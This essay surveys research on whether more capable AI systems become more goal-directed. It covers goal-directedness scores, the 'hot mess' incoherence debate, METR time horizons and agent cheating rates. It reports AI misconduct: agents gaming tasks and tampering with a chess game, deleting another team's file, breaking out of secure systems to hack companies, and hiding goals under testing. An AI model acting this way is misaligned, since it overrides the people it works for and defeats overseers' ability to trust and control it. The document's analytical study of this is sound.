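Making an AI system a better engineer may also make it more determined in pursuing goals. Soares expects this because he thinks being good at long tasks is nearly the same thing as wanting things. Drexler thinks AI systems can provide that skill without having lasting goals, and some AI researchers have argued that systems become less consistent as they get smarter. Since 2023, researchers have measured how fully language models use their abilities, how consistent their mistakes are, how long a task they can finish and how often they cheat. These studies don't directly measure how strongly a system pursues a goal of its own, but they do rule out some of the simpler answers.

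### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model that does badly at a task may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities towards a given goal, and measure it like this:

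$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of random choices}}{\text{best result its abilities allow} - \text{result of random choices}}$$

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, and random pairs average 15 centimetres. One model measures blocks well enough to reach 17 centimetres but builds a tower of 16, so it scores 1/2. Another measures less well and could reach at most 16 centimetres, which it does, so it scores 1.

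The researchers tested each ability separately to find out what a model could do. They first asked the model only to find the height of one block. It could measure the block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by up to about 10 per cent. The researchers recorded the model's errors in finding the height, then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task with errors of that size. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and build those towers while the program sometimes changed the model's moves at random. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks.

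Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a bigger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better but fell well short of what it could do.

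The models' goal-directedness scores fell in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But the order had little to do with how well the models performed. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a given set of towers, yet no better than the other models when it also had to work out which towers to build. This is evidence against a close link between skill and goal-directedness, at least for eight models from early 2025 in a toy world. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which think at length before they answer, because these often made up the program's replies. This omission is serious because the agents companies now sell rely heavily on such reasoning.

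The score also covers only the goal in the instructions. A model that measures each block once could be trying to finish quickly, as its developers may have trained it to do, even if that makes the tower worse. People who fear catastrophe worry about goals that nobody gave the AI, so a low score on an assigned goal isn't reassuring.

### Inside a navigating agent

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines in more detail how a single model, OpenAI's fairly small GPT-OSS-20B, navigates grids 7 to 15 squares wide, ranging from obstacle-free to full mazes. Over 3,000 runs, the model made more wrong moves on larger and more cluttered grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no detectable difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

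The model also sometimes went after keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. This behaviour was a little like that of the video game player that kept collecting shields when there were no monsters.

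The researchers then trained *probes*, small programs for reading information from a model's internal numbers. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, along with plans several moves long. The internal numbers contained more information about the general layout and the longer plan before the model reasoned in words, and more about the next move afterwards. The agent's moves mostly fitted the recovered map, so some of its mistakes may have been sensible moves on a slightly wrong map.

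This is some evidence that looking inside an agent is more worthwhile than suggested by Rajcic and Søgaard, whose probes found nothing useful in their small sorting networks. But a study of one model can't show a trend. That would require running the same probes on a series of models to see whether the stronger ones plan further ahead.

### The hot mess theory

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the *hot mess theory*, which holds that the more intelligent something is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. By "coherent" he meant roughly that the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, which is looser than coherence in decision theory. He thought the theory made it unlikely that a superintelligence would single-mindedly pursue the wrong goal.

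Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a survey of 14 scientists he knew. Some listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five others then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence. Within each category, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. He treated this as a pilot study, partly because the raters disagreed a lot about coherence. He also noted that a clever creature might look incoherent only because people don't understand its plans.

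Even if AI systems become less coherent as they become more capable, they could still be dangerous. As Sohl-Dickstein pointed out, what a system achieves is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If ability rises from 10 to 100 while that share falls from 80 to 30 per cent, the product still rises from 8 to 30. Google, for example, is presumably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is far more powerful.

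Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the theory on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts. *Bias* is how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

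$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose a delivery robot is supposed to stop at house number 10:

| Where the robot stops | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| At 8 half the time and 12 half the time | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| At 10 half the time and 14 half the time | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

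The first robot looks as if it is trying to reach the wrong house, while the second looks unreliable. For a set of questions, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Even on the same question, when a model happened to reason for longer than usual, it was right about as often, but its errors varied more. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, though an agent can't do that with irreversible actions.

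The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers took this to mean that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

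They concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a post about the paper, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Whether inconsistent errors mean inconsistent aims

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that the paper's measure has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would hardly ever go wrong, but its error-incoherence would be almost 1.

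If a system has a 50 per cent chance of failing each pass-or-fail task, its error-incoherence is 50 per cent. If it improves until that chance is 1 per cent, its error-incoherence rises to 99 per cent. Error-incoherence can therefore rise just because a system gets better. This can't fully explain the paper's results, because the Qwen3 models' error-incoherence fell on easy questions even as the models improved. But it makes error-incoherence a poor guide to whether a very capable system would be dangerous.

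A system can also make inconsistent errors while having a consistent aim. A chess player who blunders in a different way each game still wants to win every time. One commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that in many games the best strategy is to choose at random, as a good poker player does when deciding whether to bluff, and the measure could count this as incoherence. A lack of skill can also be mistaken for a different aim. RobertM noted that the small networks in the bowl experiment missed the target because they weren't good enough to hit it, not because they were aiming at something else.

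An AI that hid its goals would be even harder to catch this way, because under testing it would behave well except for honest mistakes, which would probably vary. One of the paper's authors answered that such an AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome that people didn't want. That is true once the AI starts to pursue the outcome, but the measurement may then come too late.

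Other critics doubted that even the result about long reasoning shows much about the models. One commenter thought the result was obvious, since harder tasks cause more mistakes of every kind and there is no reason to expect deliberate misbehaviour to increase too. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that the comparison within single questions has a different flaw. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. This would be a property of the questions and would produce the same pattern whichever model answered them.

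One defender of the paper argued that if training produces a powerful general ability to achieve things before it fixes the AI's goals, the AI should fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal, and its failures should look alike. Varied failures would then be some evidence that training doesn't work this way. This seems right, but the evidence is weak because the tasks had known answers and gave the models little reason to pursue anything else.

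The paper's authors posted two replies under *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*. The first acknowledged that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. In the second, its author apologised for a hastily written blog post but defended the paper, arguing that a nearly perfect model with varied errors is still safer because its bad behaviour is less likely to be the same across time or between copies. This is a good point about disasters in which many copies of a model must work together to take over, since they would find that hard if each copy went wrong in its own way.

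The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout, and the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent". The paper also accepts that consistent error could come to dominate if developers train a very capable AI towards a badly chosen objective, but it still forecasts that advanced AI will tend to fail in ways that don't amount to pursuing any stable goal. The experiments give much better support to the narrower claim that when the tested models failed after a lot of reasoning, they tended to fail differently each time.

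### The predictions of 2023 and the growth of long tasks

By late 2026, AI systems could do much longer tasks than the ones Soares and his critics were arguing about. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the figures in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year, compared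 with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different assumptions about the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours might be 17 or 92. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

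Performance on paid work has risen similarly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

Models still do worse when nobody can easily check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can grade the result, so the growth in the length of tasks models can complete may partly reflect which tasks developers can reward.

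Both Soares and the sceptic who made the prediction about novels can accept these figures. A system can't do a week's work without getting past many obstacles, so in Soares's behaviourist sense AI clearly wants more than it did in 2023. But the sceptic predicted that systems wouldn't need goals that outlast their tasks, and the figures don't show whether they have such goals.

Recent evidence has been less favourable to the hot mess theory, which says that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. Models have become much more capable, and they can now work towards a result for much longer. Sohl-Dickstein wrote in 2023 that people should worry if intelligence and coherence began to increase together. But the length of time a model can work towards a result doesn't measure coherence in his sense, because a company can finish a big project while its departments work against one another.

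### Cheating and capability

An AI that gets better at long tasks could also become more willing to break rules to finish them. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. It includes the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

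| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures do not fit well with the idea that capability by itself makes AI cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated equally often, although Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's results on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated least.

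But a strong model has less need to cheat, because it can often do the job properly. A low rate of cheating may therefore reflect skill as much as honesty. An older experiment by Palisade Research avoided this problem by telling models to beat Stockfish at chess, which they couldn't do fairly. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 36 per cent of its runs, while the later and more capable o3 did so in 88 per cent. It would be very useful to know how often the models in Gray Swan's table would cheat if they couldn't succeed honestly.

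The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. The models did so in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, with 475 runs per model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These rates are lower bounds, because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some. Three successive OpenAI models had rates of 14.1, 11.4 and 12.6 per cent, with no steady trend, and chance could easily explain differences that small. The institute concluded that cheating depends heavily on training techniques, "not just raw capability", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

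The same model can also behave very differently in different settings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94 per cent cheated too. The habit also carried over to a new problem. Among agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70 per cent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen no earlier work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

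So capability alone doesn't determine how an AI will behave, and developers can apparently do a lot to change its behaviour. But this doesn't show that the two are independent. The same reinforcement learning that makes models better at long tasks also rewards them for fooling the grader, and the companies with the lowest rates may just put more work into correcting this. Vaid's results also cast doubt on whether a single rate captures a model's disposition, since a model that scores 1 per cent alone might score far higher in a team.

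Cheating doesn't establish goal-directedness either, because an agent that fakes a result may be determinedly pursuing a high score or may be taking the easy way out. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the concern that small-scale cheating is a warning about what a model would do when more is at stake. One reason to take this concern seriously, described by InternetUA, is Anthropic researchers' finding that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in worse ways. This finding still leaves a large gap between faking a result and trying to seize power.

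### The incidents of 2026

*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal systems and broke into companies, including Hugging Face. That summer, agents built on both companies' models also took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

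People disagree about whether to call these agents "rogue". Hiscott and colleagues do, while Stokel-Walker's headline puts the word in quotation marks. Ward says that nothing malfunctioned in the chess experiment and the models pursued the objective they were given, and he sees the same pattern in the incidents. The word fits if it means acting outside the limits people set. But Carlsmith's sense requires an AI to seek power and try to keep it, and these reports don't establish that the agents sought access for anything beyond their task.

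The agent Ward describes does whatever its objective requires and treats a security barrier as one more obstacle. Soares predicted much the same behaviour, so Ward's description is less comforting than it may sound.

The incidents are weak evidence of a trend. Earlier models might have been just as inclined to do this kind of damage but were probably not skilled enough. Companies were also running far more agents in 2026 than in 2023. Without knowing how many agents had a similar opportunity and didn't take it, we can't tell whether agents have become more inclined to break out or only better at it.

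### Results that would favour each side

The most informative test would be to give models of very different strength a long task they can't complete honestly, and count how many report failure. If the strongest models cheated most, as in the chess experiment, that would support Soares's view, especially if training against cheating stopped working as time horizons grew. If the strongest models admitted failure even after months of work, that would support the view that developers can make models skilled without making them dangerously persistent.

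The important comparison for the hot mess theory is between repeated runs of the same long job. Suppose an agent does something forbidden in 10 out of 30 runs. If it pursued a different goal each time, that would support Sohl-Dickstein's view that AI failures will resemble industrial accidents. If it used different methods but pursued the same goal in all ten, such as getting more computing power than the job needed, that would be much more worrying. Gray Swan already repeats its tests five times, so its records could show whether a model cheats every time in a few scenarios or occasionally in all of them.

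Measuring Everitt and colleagues' score over several generations of models could also settle part of the dispute. A steady rise towards 1 would mean that models were using a growing share of their ability on the goals people give them. That would support the view that goal-directedness grows with capability, but it would be good news for safety unless the models also began to put more effort into goals that nobody gave them.
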